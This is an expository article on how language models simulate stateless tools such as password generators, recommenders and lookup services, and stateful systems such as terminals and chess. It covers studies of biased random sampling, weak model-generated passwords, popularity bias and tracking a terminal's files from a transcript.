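# Large language models as simulators of tools and environments: stateless functions and stateful systems

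## What it means to simulate a tool or an environment

A language model simulates a tool by writing the tool's outputs without running the software. The user describes the tool in a prompt, sends it inputs, and gets back text in the format the real tool would use. The same method extends to whole environments, such as an operating system, a website or a text adventure game. ChatGPT users were doing this within days of the chatbot's release in November 2022. Developers now do it in bulk to train and test AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks through a series of commands or tool calls.

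Many of the early prompts survive in a public collection, *Awesome ChatGPT Prompts* (Akın, 2022). Its first entry, dated 5 December 2022, asks the model to act as a Linux terminal, the text window where a user types commands to the Linux operating system. The model is to answer each command with what the terminal would show, in one code block and without explanations. The user can also address the model in ordinary English by putting the text in curly brackets. The first command is `pwd`, which prints the name of the current directory. According to prompts.chat, which now hosts the collection, Akın started it to organize prompts when ChatGPT had no history feature. Other users soon added their own.

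One later entry, also available as PromptHub's *Password Generator*, looks much like the terminal prompt. It names a piece of software, describes the inputs and forbids commentary. The user supplies a length and the numbers of capital letters, lowercase letters, digits and special characters, and the model returns a password.

The two prompts still ask for different things. A reader can judge a password from the request alone, without knowing any earlier ones, as the prompt's own example shows. It requests eight characters, but the one capital, five lowercase letters, two digits and one special character it specifies add up to nine. The sample answer, "D5%t9Bgf", has two capitals and three lowercase letters. To check a terminal's reply to `ls`, the command that lists the files in a directory, a reader needs to know the earlier commands, because the right reply depends on which directory the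 user has moved to and which files have been created, renamed or deleted there.

### Writing the output without running the program

A language model maps a text to a probability distribution over the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as

$$P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$$

where $w_1 \ldots w_n$ is the text so far, or context. A program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the context, and repeats the step until the reply is complete. To turn this into a chatbot, a developer starts the context with a prompt that sets the scene and then alternates the user's text with the model's. The context grows with each turn.

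In this basic arrangement, only text passes from one turn to the next. (Chat services cache calculations to save time, but the cache holds only what the model would otherwise recompute from the same text.) A reply therefore has two sources: the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, and the transcript, which is the visible record of inputs and outputs that the model receives again at each turn.

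Shanahan and colleagues call the resulting behaviour role-play. If the context describes a character, the model tends to produce something that character would say, because that is the most plausible continuation. They distinguish the simulator, which is the model together with the sampling procedure and the interface, from the simulacrum, which is the character and exists only while the simulator runs. They write about characters, chiefly the helpful assistant, but the account also applies to software. If the context describes a Linux terminal and then gives the command `pwd`, a likely continuation is `/home/user`. In this case, the simulacrum is the terminal.

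The metaphor fits imperfectly. Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, which are trained only to predict text, and they thought it unclear how far the metaphor applies to chatbots, which are trained further. Simulating software also leaves less room for improvisation than playing a friendly assistant, because `pwd` has only one correct output on a given machine.

When a real terminal receives `rm report.txt`, the operating system removes the file, and later commands fail to find it. A language model role-playing a terminal has no file to remove. Its later replies can reflect the deletion only if the model takes account of the `rm report.txt` line earlier in the transcript. If it doesn't, its output may treat the file as still present, an error that a real terminal would not make even if it were slow or badly configured.

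Simulating a tool also avoids real effects, such as money spent on a mistaken purchase. *Gecko* (2026) describes an environment in which an AI agent rehearses a plan with simulated tools. A helper model receives the agent's tool call, the tool's schema (a formal description of its inputs and outputs) and the current state of the task, and writes a plausible response. The agent revises its plan based on these responses before using the real tools.

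*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, adds cases in which developers cannot practically run the real system because its operations are irreversible, its owner keeps it private or no public version exists. A simulator can also produce rare faults on request. In one prompt, the Qwen team describes a machine with only 2 GB of free disk space, where installing a large software library must fail during unpacking, after the download finishes. The model writes the error message that a real full disk would cause.

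Jonas Degrave's experiment made the idea popular, and Akın's terminal entry cites his blog post. *Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT* (Willison, 2022) drew attention to the experiment on the day Akın's collection began. Degrave prompted ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal, then created a file and displayed it, and ChatGPT returned the correct contents. The simulated machine later printed the first ten prime numbers, reported that it had no graphics processor and browsed an imaginary internet. By the end, as Willison put it, ChatGPT was hallucinating responses from imagined versions of itself.

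Degrave's session showed that a general chatbot, with no special training for the purpose, could imitate a terminal convincingly for at least a while. It was weaker evidence for Degrave's conclusion that ChatGPT understood Linux machines to be stateful. It was a single session, with no real machine running the same commands for comparison. The text of the file was also still in the transcript when Degrave asked to see it, so ChatGPT could have copied it from there. Systematic tests of whether models track file contents came later.

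### The same input after two histories

The difference between the password generator and the terminal has a simple formal expression. A stateless function is a tool whose output, or distribution of outputs, depends only on the current input:

$$y \sim p(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output, and $\sim$ means "drawn from". A calculator puts all the probability on one output, while a password generator spreads it over every password that satisfies the request. The song recommender in *Awesome ChatGPT Prompts* takes one song and returns a playlist of ten similar ones. It also has many acceptable outputs, and none of them depends on the songs the user asked about before.

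A stateful system needs a second ingredient:

$$(s', o) = T(s, a)$$

The letter $a$ stands for the action, such as a command, and $s$ for the state before it. The transition $T$ yields a new state $s'$ and an observation $o$, which is the output that the user or agent sees. The state is everything about the past that can still affect future outputs. In a terminal, it includes the files, the current directory and any running programs. The command `ls` prints output that depends on the state but doesn't change it. The command `rm` normally changes the state and prints nothing. A state change with no informative output is called a silent change.

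*EnvSimBench* (2026), a test of language models as simulators, defines the new state and the observation as two separate functions and adds a third argument for runtime inputs such as the current time. This argument is useful for a command like `date`, whose output changes from one minute to the next even when no earlier command has changed anything. The change comes from the clock, so it doesn't show that the output depends on past inputs.

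A tool is stateful if the range of correct answers to the same input can depend on what happened earlier. For example, the terminal command `cat notes.txt` displays a file. If the user has just written a shopping list to `notes.txt`, the correct answer is the list, but if the user has just deleted the file, it is an error message. The terminal is therefore stateful. A password generator is stateless, because a request for a twelve-character password has the same range of correct answers whether it is the user's first request or the twenty-first.

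For a random tool, the test should compare distributions of correct outputs, since a password generator should return different passwords even after identical histories. One pair of histories that yields different answers proves that a system has state, but getting the same answer from a pair doesn't prove that it is stateless. For example, `pwd` gives the same output however many files the user has created, and its output changes only when the user moves to another directory.

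A model that simulates a stateless tool may not behave like one, because it computes every reply from the whole transcript. If it simulates a password generator, for example, twenty earlier passwords can influence the next one even though they should not. The model has to disregard most of its context to simulate a stateless function well, whereas for a stateful system it has to work out from that context exactly what still affects the next reply.

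A tool's name is a poor guide to whether the tool has state. The synonym finder in *Awesome ChatGPT Prompts* returns up to ten synonyms for a word, which a stateless function could do, but it also lets the user type "More of x" to get further synonyms for the word x. The right reply to that request depends on which synonyms the user has already seen, so the tool has state.

### Worlds that are fixed but unseen

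Some tools look stateless from the outside but still require a simulator to stay consistent with its earlier answers. One example is the collection's terminal for SQL, a language for querying databases. The prompt describes a database with four tables (Products, Users, Orders and Suppliers) but doesn't give their contents. The first command requests ten rows from Products. Such a query reads the database without changing it, so a real database that received only queries of this kind would return the same rows for the same query, whatever the user had asked earlier. By the two-histories test, it behaves as a stateless function.

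The model, however, has no database and must invent the rows. Once it has written that a product costs 12 dollars, every later reply that gives the product's price has to match. Earlier replies settle part of what the imagined database contains, so the simulator has to treat the transcript as evidence about the simulated world, even though no action in the transcript has changed that world.

Probability theory makes the distinction exact. For two requests $x_1$ and $x_2$ to a stateless function, the outputs are independent:

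$$p(y_1, y_2 \mid x_1, x_2) = p(y_1 \mid x_1)\, p(y_2 \mid x_2)$$

For two queries to a fixed but unseen world $w$, they generally are not:

$$p(o_1, o_2 \mid x_1, x_2) = \sum_w p(w)\, p(o_1 \mid w, x_1)\, p(o_2 \mid w, x_2)$$

The sum is over all the worlds that the prompt allows. The answer to one query rules out some of these worlds, and the answer to the other must come from one of those that remain. The order of the queries doesn't matter because swapping them leaves the formula the same. But in a changing world, displaying a file and then deleting it gives a different result from deleting it and then trying to display it.

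| What the model simulates | Examples | Must replies fit earlier ones? | Can the user reorder the inputs without changing the correct answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless function | Password generator, song recommender | No | Yes |
| Fixed but unseen world | Read-only database, search engine, product catalogue | Yes | Yes |
| Changing world | Linux terminal, text adventure game | Yes | Often not |

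Researchers often divide tools into two classes, stateless and stateful. *Qwen-AgentWorld* counts web search as stateless and terminals and operating systems as stateful, but adds that in the stateless case the conversation history carries the state implicitly. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), which trains agents on tools that a small language model simulates, takes stateless tools as its default and treats stateful ones in a separate experiment. This two-way division can hide the need for a simulator's answers to agree with one another, and it can mislead about particular products. The SQL terminal's state changes as soon as the user inserts or deletes a row. *Awesome ChatGPT Prompts* includes a search engine, Solr, to which the user adds documents during the session, so the same search should return more as the index grows.

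An unseen world may be invented or real, and a real one is harder to simulate. The example database can have any contents that stay consistent, but a simulated search of the actual web or a company's staff directory must also match the facts. Shanahan and colleagues suggest generating the same reply several times as a partial check. Answers that a model makes up tend to vary widely in meaning, while answers based on information in its weights vary little. A stable answer can still be wrong, however. In their example, a model trained on data from before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup would keep naming France as champions.

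A language model simulating a tool cannot supply a fact that is in neither the transcript nor its weights. *MCP-Persona* (2026) encountered this problem when comparing simulated tools with 14 real ones from Lark, a workplace software suite. A simulator with sound logic may still give the wrong response because it lacks a user ID that exists in the real system. For each of 50 recorded interactions, the researchers therefore worked out what must have existed beforehand and added it to the simulator. Their simulated tools are programs that don't use a language model to write each reply, so the problem comes from the missing data and would affect any kind of simulator.

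The same gap exists at the start of a terminal simulation, when the machine already has files and programs that no command in the transcript created. The Qwen team's sample prompt narrows it by specifying the operating system version, the installed programming languages, and a 64 GB disk with 41 GB free. The model has to invent any details the prompt leaves out and keep later output consistent with them. For example, Degrave's imaginary internet offered version 1.12.1 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The number was plausible, though nothing earlier in the session determined it, and any later command that looked up the latest version should have returned the same one.

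### Worlds that change

A simulator of a changing world has to do more than stay consistent. *Qwen-AgentWorld* uses the term language world model for a text generator that predicts an environment's next observation from the prompt, the history of actions and observations, and the current action. The state $s$ is not among these inputs. *EnvSimBench* points out that a simulator with only the history has three jobs at once: to reconstruct the current state, to predict how the action changes it, and to write the output. With $h$ for the history, the correct prediction is

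$$p(o \mid h, a) = \sum_s p(s \mid h)\, p(o \mid s, a)$$

The factor $p(s \mid h)$ describes the reconstruction of the state $s$ from the history $h$. If the prompt gives the full starting state and every command has a definite effect, only one state is possible, and the model can find it by applying the commands in order. Suppose a user writes "milk" to a file, copies the file to `old.txt`, and overwrites the original with "eggs". None of these commands prints anything, but the correct reply to `cat old.txt` is "milk", even though "eggs" was written more recently. A model that gets this wrong has begun to show state drift, a growing gap between the state that the simulation implies and the state that the real system would be in. Sometimes the history leaves several states possible, as in a game of Hangman with a secret word. The part of the state that the history does not determine is called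 hidden state.

Some early prompts make it easier to reconstruct the state by having the model print it. In *Awesome ChatGPT Prompts*, a simulated spreadsheet shows all ten of its rows in every reply, and a chemical reaction vessel lists the substances inside it after each reaction. The model can then work from the latest printout and one new action. In the chess prompt, the players exchange only moves, and the prompt includes a reminder to update the board "in your mind". Unless a developer adds a hidden scratchpad, the model has nowhere to store the board between turns and must work out the position from the list of moves each time.

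A model can make invalid moves even when it prints the state. The prompt for Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five marks in a row, has the model print the whole board after every move. The prompt's entry still includes a note to regenerate the response if ChatGPT makes an invalid move.

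## One-shot tools: password generators, recommenders and lookup services

A password generator is a stateless function, so a model can simulate it without keeping track of a changing state, as it must for Gomoku or a terminal. The model only has to sample an output from the right distribution, $p(y \mid x)$, but models often fail to do even that.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) treats several such failures as kinds of miscalibration. One kind is a mismatch between the distribution $q_\theta(y \mid x)$ that a model produces and the target $p^*(y \mid x)$ it should produce. For a password generator, the target is as flat as possible, and for a postcode lookup service, it is a single answer. For a song recommender, nobody can write down exactly how likely each good playlist should be.

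### Measuring the randomness of a password

A real password generator picks each character independently and gives every character the same chance. Entropy measures how unpredictable the result is. For a distribution $D$, *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses the standard definition

$$H(D) = \sum_x -D(x)\log_2 D(x)$$

which gives an answer in bits. When all outputs are equally likely, the sum reduces to the base-2 logarithm of their number. For a password of length $\ell$ over an alphabet $A$, that is $\ell \log_2 |A|$, the formula that *Qatsi* (2025), a design for a password generator, applies to its own output. An English-language keyboard can type 94 characters other than the space, so a random 16-character password has

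$$16 \log_2 94 \approx 104.9 \text{ bits}$$

An attacker who tried a trillion passwords a second would need about a trillion years to try them all.

Entropy is an average, and an average can hide a weak point. Attackers try the likeliest passwords first, so they benefit most from the single most probable output. Min-entropy measures how probable that output is:

$$H_\infty(D) = -\log_2 \max_x D(x)$$

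Suppose a faulty generator returns the same string in a quarter of fresh calls and a uniformly random 16-character password in the rest. An attacker who knows the repeated string gets into one account in four on the first guess. The generator's min-entropy is only $-\log_2 \tfrac{1}{4} = 2$ bits, even though its Shannon entropy is still about 79 bits, which would suggest that the passwords are safe.

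### Fifty fresh conversations

Irregular, an AI security company, reports a direct test in *Vibe Password Generation* (February 2026). It sent the prompt "Please generate a password" to each of three models 50 times, each in a new conversation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 returned only 30 different passwords, and one of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, came up 18 times. That frequency puts the min-entropy at roughly 1.5 bits, even lower than in the example above. Two people who each asked for a password would both receive this string about 13 per cent of the time.

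The 50 passwords look much alike. Six characters, including L, 9 and m, occur in all of them, and most letters of the alphabet never occur. No password repeats a character, although about three-quarters of truly random 16-character passwords would. Irregular calculated the entropy at each position from how often each character occurred there, then added the results. The total was about 27 bits, compared with 98 bits for a random password drawn from the 70 characters that Irregular assumed. This method treats the positions as independent, so it overstates the total whenever one character helps to predict another.

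OpenAI's interface returns the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step, so Irregular could estimate the entropy of GPT-5.2's passwords more directly. One 20-character password had about 20 bits of entropy, but should have had more than 120. Its fifteenth character, a 2, had a probability of 99.7 per cent. Twenty bits correspond to roughly one million passwords, which an attacker can try in seconds if nothing limits the number of guesses. The third model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, began almost half its passwords with an upper- or lowercase K.

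Password meters detected none of these problems. Several, including the one in the password manager KeePass, rated a password from Claude Opus 4.6 at about 100 bits. A meter scores a single string using assumptions about how it was produced, but entropy is a property of the actual process. A user can check a password's length and character types from one reply, but needs many replies to judge how random the generator is.

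GitGuardian, a company that searches published code for leaked credentials, repeated the test on 40 models from 11 providers, with 200 passwords from each. Only 35 per cent of the passwords from Claude Opus 4.6 were unique, compared with between 50 and 60 per cent for the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The GPT-5 family never repeated a password, but 200 passwords are too few to show that they are strong. If a model chose evenly among the million or so strings that a 20-bit estimate implies, 200 calls would produce a repeat only about 2 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2's passwords also shared long fragments. The sequence `vQ7!mZ` appeared in 6 per cent of them, about 41 billion times as often as expected by chance.

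More than half of the Claude Opus passwords in Irregular's sample began with a capital G, while all of those in GitGuardian's began with a lowercase letter. The prompts or settings probably differed, and such differences can evidently change which characters a model produces most often. Both samples still showed little variety.

GitGuardian also used its samples to build Markov chains, simple statistical models that predict each character from those just before it. The chains correctly identified which model had generated a new password 55 per cent of the time. The company then ran them on 34 million passwords that appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026, and classified 28,000 as generated by language models. That is fewer than one in a thousand, and GitGuardian does not consider the problem widespread. But an attacker could use the same chains to generate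 likely guesses, and password-cracking software already has a mode for this.

Models also miss parts of the request that are easy to check. In an earlier test, Alexey Antonov of the security company Kaspersky generated 1,000 passwords with models including ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek. Between 26 and 32 per cent of the passwords lacked either digits or symbols, although the models' own output stated that a good password needs both.

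Researchers test real password generators far more strictly. *That Was Then, This Is Now* (2019), an evaluation of 13 password managers, collected a million passwords for most combinations of manager, length and character set. It searched them for non-random patterns with statistical tests and a neural network trained to guess passwords, but noted that no known test can prove a generator random. Fifty calls are enough to show that Claude Opus 4.6's passwords are not random, but a sample of that size could not establish that any model's passwords are.

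### Why prediction makes a poor random source

Chatbot-generated passwords are weak because of the probabilities the model assigns to characters. The program that picks each token normally uses a conventional random number generator, so if the model gave all 94 characters equal probability at every position, its passwords would be as unpredictable as a password manager's.

Training pushes this distribution away from flatness. A model scores well in training when it puts high probability on the token that comes next. An even spread is the best prediction only where the text is unpredictable, and people rarely write unpredictable text, perhaps even when they give examples of strong passwords. The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant makes the distribution even less flat. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports the probabilities that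 models assign when asked for a random digit. Qwen3-8B put 66 per cent on one digit and 31 per cent on another. Its base version, before assistant training, gave every digit between 5 and 14 per cent.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tracked sampling accuracy in OLMo-2, an open model with a published checkpoint for each stage of training. They measured the total variation distance between the requested distribution and the distribution of the model's outputs, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. The distance was 0.236 for the base model and rose to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 0.442 after training on problems with checkable solutions. The base models in the study also failed some of the tests, so assistant training worsens an existing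 weakness.

Jang and colleagues used GPT-4o for most of their other experiments. They asked it for each kind of random choice 200 times, in separate calls. The last two columns of the table below show the results converted to min-entropy.

| Request | Most frequent answer | Share of calls | Min-entropy (bits) | Min-entropy of a fair draw (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 0.4 | 6.6 |
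| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 0.04 | 3.3 |
| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Coin toss | Heads | 85% | 0.2 | 1.0 |

GPT-4o could describe a distribution much more accurately than it could sample from one. When Jang and colleagues prompted it to give answer A with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3, it returned A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 0.7 and 0.3. Across five such tasks, the average distance from the target was 0.03 for descriptions and 0.52 for separate draws. Naming the bias in the prompt left the distance for separate draws at 0.52, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it only to 0.43. A model can reason through a sampling procedure, but it still has to make up the random number that the procedure starts with.

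Raising the temperature, which flattens the distribution before the draw, doesn't make the method work either. Jang and colleagues calculated that turning some of GPT-4o's strongest preferences into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. Irregular tried Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum of 1.0 and got the favourite password twice in ten calls. When Gu and colleagues raised the temperature above 2 on models that allow it, the draws still failed the statistical tests, and the models increasingly broke the required answer format.

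The weakness extends well beyond passwords. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions. It compared 1,000 numbers collected from separate calls for each distribution with 1,000 written in a single reply. With separate calls, ten models failed the statistical test on every distribution, and the eleventh passed only one. Failing with a sample of 1,000 can reflect quite small deviations, but these were large. For numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the models' numbers and the ideal ones was about 0.15, compared with 0.25 for a model that always answered 0.5.

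Models did somewhat better when they wrote all the numbers in one reply. The best model passed 40 per cent of the tests, and for the even distribution between 0 and 1 the gap shrank to about 0.01 in several models. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to self-correction, because a model that can see its earlier numbers can avoid the ones it has overused. The models therefore handle a stateless task partly by keeping a record, which a true random generator does not need. In the two models that Zhao and colleagues tested at greater length, however, accuracy declined again beyond about 1,000 numbers.

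A model's earlier outputs can also affect its later ones. *FLIPS* (2026) identifies a model from its "random" bits, using statistics on how each bit depends on the bits before it. A sound generator should show no such dependence.

### Handing the draw to a real generator

The reliable remedy is to let other software make the random choice. Irregular recommends `openssl rand`, a command that returns random bytes from a cryptographic generator, or the operating system's random source. The model then only has to run the command and pass on the result, so it is no longer simulating the password generator.

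A model with access to a secure password generator may not use it. In Irregular's tests, the coding assistant Claude Code with Opus 4.6 typically ran a secure command when asked to "generate" a password, but it made up the password itself when asked to "suggest" one. Irregular therefore advises developers to rely on technical controls that block or replace passwords the model makes up, and to use written instructions only as a supplement.

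Running code to draw random numbers can fail in a less obvious way, by returning the same numbers on every call. Conventional random number generators have an internal state, which starts from a number called a seed and advances with each draw. Users can treat the generator as stateless because its outputs don't reveal its position in the sequence. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code to draw numbers, each call started a fresh copy of Python, apparently with the same seed, so the draws came out the same. Seeding from the current time fixed this when the model followed the instruction to do so, though a clock is too predictable a seed for passwords. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models access to a sampler that keeps its state between calls.

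They also found that larger models handle the deterministic part well. When the prompt included a random number between 0 and 1, Qwen3-32B could use it to choose fairly among seven colours by dividing the interval into seven equal parts. A developer can therefore supply the random number and have the model convert it into a choice.

A language model that produces some passwords more often than others can still be a secure generator if someone measures the probabilities. In *LLM-Generated Passphrases That Are Secure and Easy to Remember*, Li, Geiping and colleagues (2025) had language models write memorable passphrases and computed the entropy of the output to guarantee its strength. That calculation needs the model's probabilities, which an ordinary chatbot user doesn't see.

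### Recommenders and the pull of the familiar

A song recommender leaves the model more freedom than a password generator. It may start from a single song, as in *Awesome ChatGPT Prompts*, or from a longer profile of the user's tastes. Hardly any playlist is plainly wrong on its own, so faults tend to show only when one compares the replies to many users.

The best-studied fault is popularity bias, which *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs* (2026) describes as recommending popular items disproportionately, often at the expense of lesser-known ones that might suit the user. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) split items into those above and below average frequency, compared the less frequent group's share of the models' correct and incorrect predictions, and concluded that the bias persists in language models. The bias can reinforce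 itself, because recommending an item more often makes it more popular.

Training text is a likely source of a recommender's bias toward popular items. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) used OLMo, whose training data is public, to count how often various names appeared in that data. The model's judgments of which name was more popular matched these counts more closely than popularity on Wikipedia, especially in larger models. A song that people write about a lot is therefore more likely to be recommended, even if a less discussed one is closer to the user's taste.

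A language model may recommend at least as well as the software it imitates. Conventional recommenders learn from records of what people watched or bought, and popular items dominate those records too. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which recommenders based on language models had less popularity bias than traditional ones, and careful prompting reduced it further. A language model can also read descriptions of tone and theme, which may help it find obscure items that few people have rated. The evidence is still limited. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) notes that most studies of ChatGPT as a recommender had focused on accuracy.

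A detailed profile doesn't guarantee variety either. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a question from an opinion survey and the age, sex, education and other attributes of an imagined person. As in a recommendation request, the model received a profile and returned a choice. For 57 per cent of the profile-question pairs, it gave the same answer in all 50 calls, though real people with the same attributes disagree with one another. Zhao and colleagues found a similar lack of variety when they asked models for 1,000 descriptions of people in coats and specified that seven coat colours should appear equally often. Llama 3.3 made 96 per cent of the coats green, although any one of those descriptions would have been acceptable on its own.

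A conventional recommender picks from a catalogue, so it can't return a song that doesn't exist. A language model writes the title and artist token by token, with no restriction to real songs, so it can pair a real artist with a plausible title that nobody ever recorded. The usual precaution is to check each suggestion against a catalogue or to put a list of candidates in the prompt.

The order of a list of candidates can also bias the choice. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random pick from "left, right, up, down, fire", the models favoured "up". With the list reordered to "up, down, left, right, fire", they favoured "left" and "right". The models favoured the third item both times. The words were arbitrary and the instruction was to choose evenly, so the effect may be weaker when there are good reasons to recommend one song over another. A developer can test for this bias by shuffling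 the candidates and repeating the request.

### Lookup services

A lookup tool, such as one that takes a country's name and returns its capital, should put all its probability on one answer. The tendency to concentrate probability, which makes a model a bad password generator, is an advantage here. GPT-4o, which could not produce a 70/30 split, followed the instruction to always output 5 without error in Jang and colleagues' tests. But the model must also concentrate on the right answer, and whether it does depends on what it has learned.

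Familiarity interferes here as well. Asked for the capital of Australia, a person may say Sydney, because Sydney comes up more often than Canberra. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models for this kind of error with multiple-choice questions. It gave each option $o$ a popularity score between 0 and 1, based on Wikipedia, and calculated

$$\text{PopGap} = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Pop}(\hat{o}) - \mathrm{Pop}(o^*)]$$

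where $\hat{o}$ is the option that the model chose and $o^*$ the correct one. A positive value means that the model's choices are on average more popular than the truth. The study also measured the correlation between correctness and the popularity of the chosen option. This was most negative in a condition called "Popular Trap" and turned positive in one called "Reverse Control". A flaw in the popularity scores alone would be unlikely to produce that reversal.

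Multiple-choice questions are easier than a real lookup because the correct answer is among the options. A simulated lookup service has to produce the answer unaided, so these results show the direction of the error better than its frequency. Shanahan and colleagues proposed asking several times as a partial check, but this may not reveal such a preference. Simulating a search of the live web requires producing far more facts unaided, and simulators score low on this task in the benchmarks discussed later.

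A real reference source solves the problem the way a real random generator solves the password problem. If the program retrieves the relevant record and adds it to the prompt, the model only has to copy the answer in the right format.

### "Another one, not one you gave me before"

Any of these tools acquires state once the user can ask for something new, as the synonym finder does with "More of x". Let $R$ be the set of outputs that the user has already received. The correct distribution is then

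$$p(y \mid x, R) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{1 - \sum_{r \in R} p(r \mid x)} \quad \text{for } y \notin R$$

and zero for anything in $R$. Rolling a die has become dealing from a deck of cards.

The extra condition against repeats makes almost no difference to a real password generator. There are about $3.7 \times 10^{31}$ possible 16-character passwords, so it will practically never repeat one, whether or not it keeps a list of earlier outputs. A recommender with a few dozen suitable songs needs that list from the second request onward.

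This kind of state is easy for a language model to track. The transcript shows every item in $R$ word for word, their order doesn't matter, and no later event removes an item from the set. Models also tend to avoid repeating earlier outputs that are in their context. Gu and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all its earlier draws and asked for another random digit. The overall digit counts were reasonably even, but the model avoided recent digits more often than expected by chance. This is a defect in a random number generator, where on average one digit in ten should match the one before it, but it is useful when a user wants a song they haven't heard yet.

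Avoiding repeats doesn't make the new answer unbiased. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, its most common choice, it picked 37 in 52 per cent of calls.

The user also has to stay in the same conversation, because the transcript of a new one is empty and the model has no record of $R$ unless someone supplies it. A user who asks Claude Opus 4.6 for a different password in a new conversation the next day may well receive the same one again.

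## Rebuilding the state of a terminal or a game from the transcript

A model only has to check the songs already listed in the transcript to avoid suggesting one twice. A terminal transcript rarely has such a list of files, because the user creates, overwrites, renames and deletes them with commands that mostly print nothing. When a later command depends on the state of the files, the model has to work it out from the earlier commands.

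A real computer stores the result of each command. *Endless Terminals* (2026), a system for training AI agents on real terminals, keeps one session alive throughout each task, so files, variables and running programs stay in place between commands. When the agent types `cat c.txt`, the operating system reads the file from storage, so deleting the record of earlier commands wouldn't change the output.

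A language model simulating a terminal has the transcript but no actual files. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, point out that the only memory a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can write to while it runs is its input window. Cached calculations don't change this, since they only save the model from recomputing the same text, but in principle they could include an up-to-date list of files after every command. Researchers have looked for something similar inside open models, with results described below.

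### Six commands

In the session below, `echo` with `>` writes a word to a file and replaces whatever the file contained, `cp` copies a file, and `mv` renames one.

| Step | Command | Output | Files afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `echo red > a.txt` | none | `a.txt`: red |
| 2 | `cp a.txt b.txt` | none | `a.txt`: red; `b.txt`: red |
| 3 | `echo blue > a.txt` | none | `a.txt`: blue; `b.txt`: red |
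| 4 | `mv b.txt c.txt` | none | `a.txt`: blue; `c.txt`: red |
| 5 | `cat c.txt` | red | unchanged |
| 6 | `cat b.txt` | error: no such file | unchanged |

The first four commands change the state but print nothing, so the model can't copy the answer to `cat c.txt` from an earlier output. The name `c.txt` appears only once before the question, in a command that mentions no colour. The wrong word is the more recent one, as in the earlier example with "milk" and "eggs".

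Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, point out that earlier outputs may not reveal a change that produced no output, so the simulator has to work out what each action did. The terminal prompt in *Qwen-AgentWorld* includes the current screen as well as the history, but after four commands that produce no output, the screen shows little more than the commands themselves.

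To get "red" from the transcript, the model has to find the commands that affect the answer. In reverse order, these are step 4, which produced `c.txt` from `b.txt`, step 2, which produced `b.txt` from `a.txt`, and step 1, which wrote "red" to `a.txt`. Step 3 also mentions `a.txt`, but it doesn't affect the answer.

The order of the commands matters too. If the user had run step 3 before step 2, the copy would have contained "blue", and so would `c.txt`. Both sessions contain the same commands, so a model that collected the relevant lines but ignored their order couldn't distinguish the two.

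A later write has to override an earlier one, but only in the file it names. Step 3 replaces the contents of `a.txt` and leaves the copy alone. Anything a command doesn't touch must stay as it was. After step 6, `cat a.txt` should still print "blue", although no command has mentioned `a.txt` since step 3. On a real computer the file stays where it is, but the model has to infer that no later command changed it. The model also has to infer the error in step 6, because no command deletes `b.txt` by name and the file is missing only because `mv` removes the old name.

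### When the start of the session is missing

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session outgrows the window, the chat program has to drop or shorten earlier turns, while a real terminal keeps its files however long the session lasts.

Suppose that steps 1 and 2 have dropped out of the transcript by the time the user types `cat c.txt`, so that it now begins with `echo blue > a.txt`. The model can still infer that `a.txt` contains "blue" and that `c.txt` used to be `b.txt`, but not what `b.txt` contained. The contents of `c.txt` are now hidden state, and the distribution $p(s \mid h)$, which put all its weight on one state while the history was complete, covers many. The model may well answer "blue", because it is the only colour left in the transcript, and the user would have no sign that anything was missing.

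Information that has dropped out of the window is still available if the remaining text repeats it. If the user had displayed `c.txt` shortly after step 4, the output "red" would still be in the window, and the model could start from there. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, limit their conclusions to texts that fit in the window and expect longer ones to need different model architectures. Models now accept much longer texts, but they can lose track of the state well before the window is full.

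### From chess moves to a chess position

Moves in a board game correspond to commands in a terminal. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) uses a notation in which `d3c4` means the piece on d3 moves to c4. The notation doesn't include the type of piece, just as `mv b.txt c.txt` doesn't include the contents of the file. A reader has to replay the game from the starting position to find out which piece moved.

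The state of a chess game includes more than the arrangement of the pieces. Castling, a joint move of king and rook, is allowed only if neither piece has moved. If the king moves and later returns to its square, the board can look as if the king had never moved, but castling is no longer legal. The state also includes whose turn it is, whether a pawn can make a special capture called en passant, and a move count used in one of the rules for draws.

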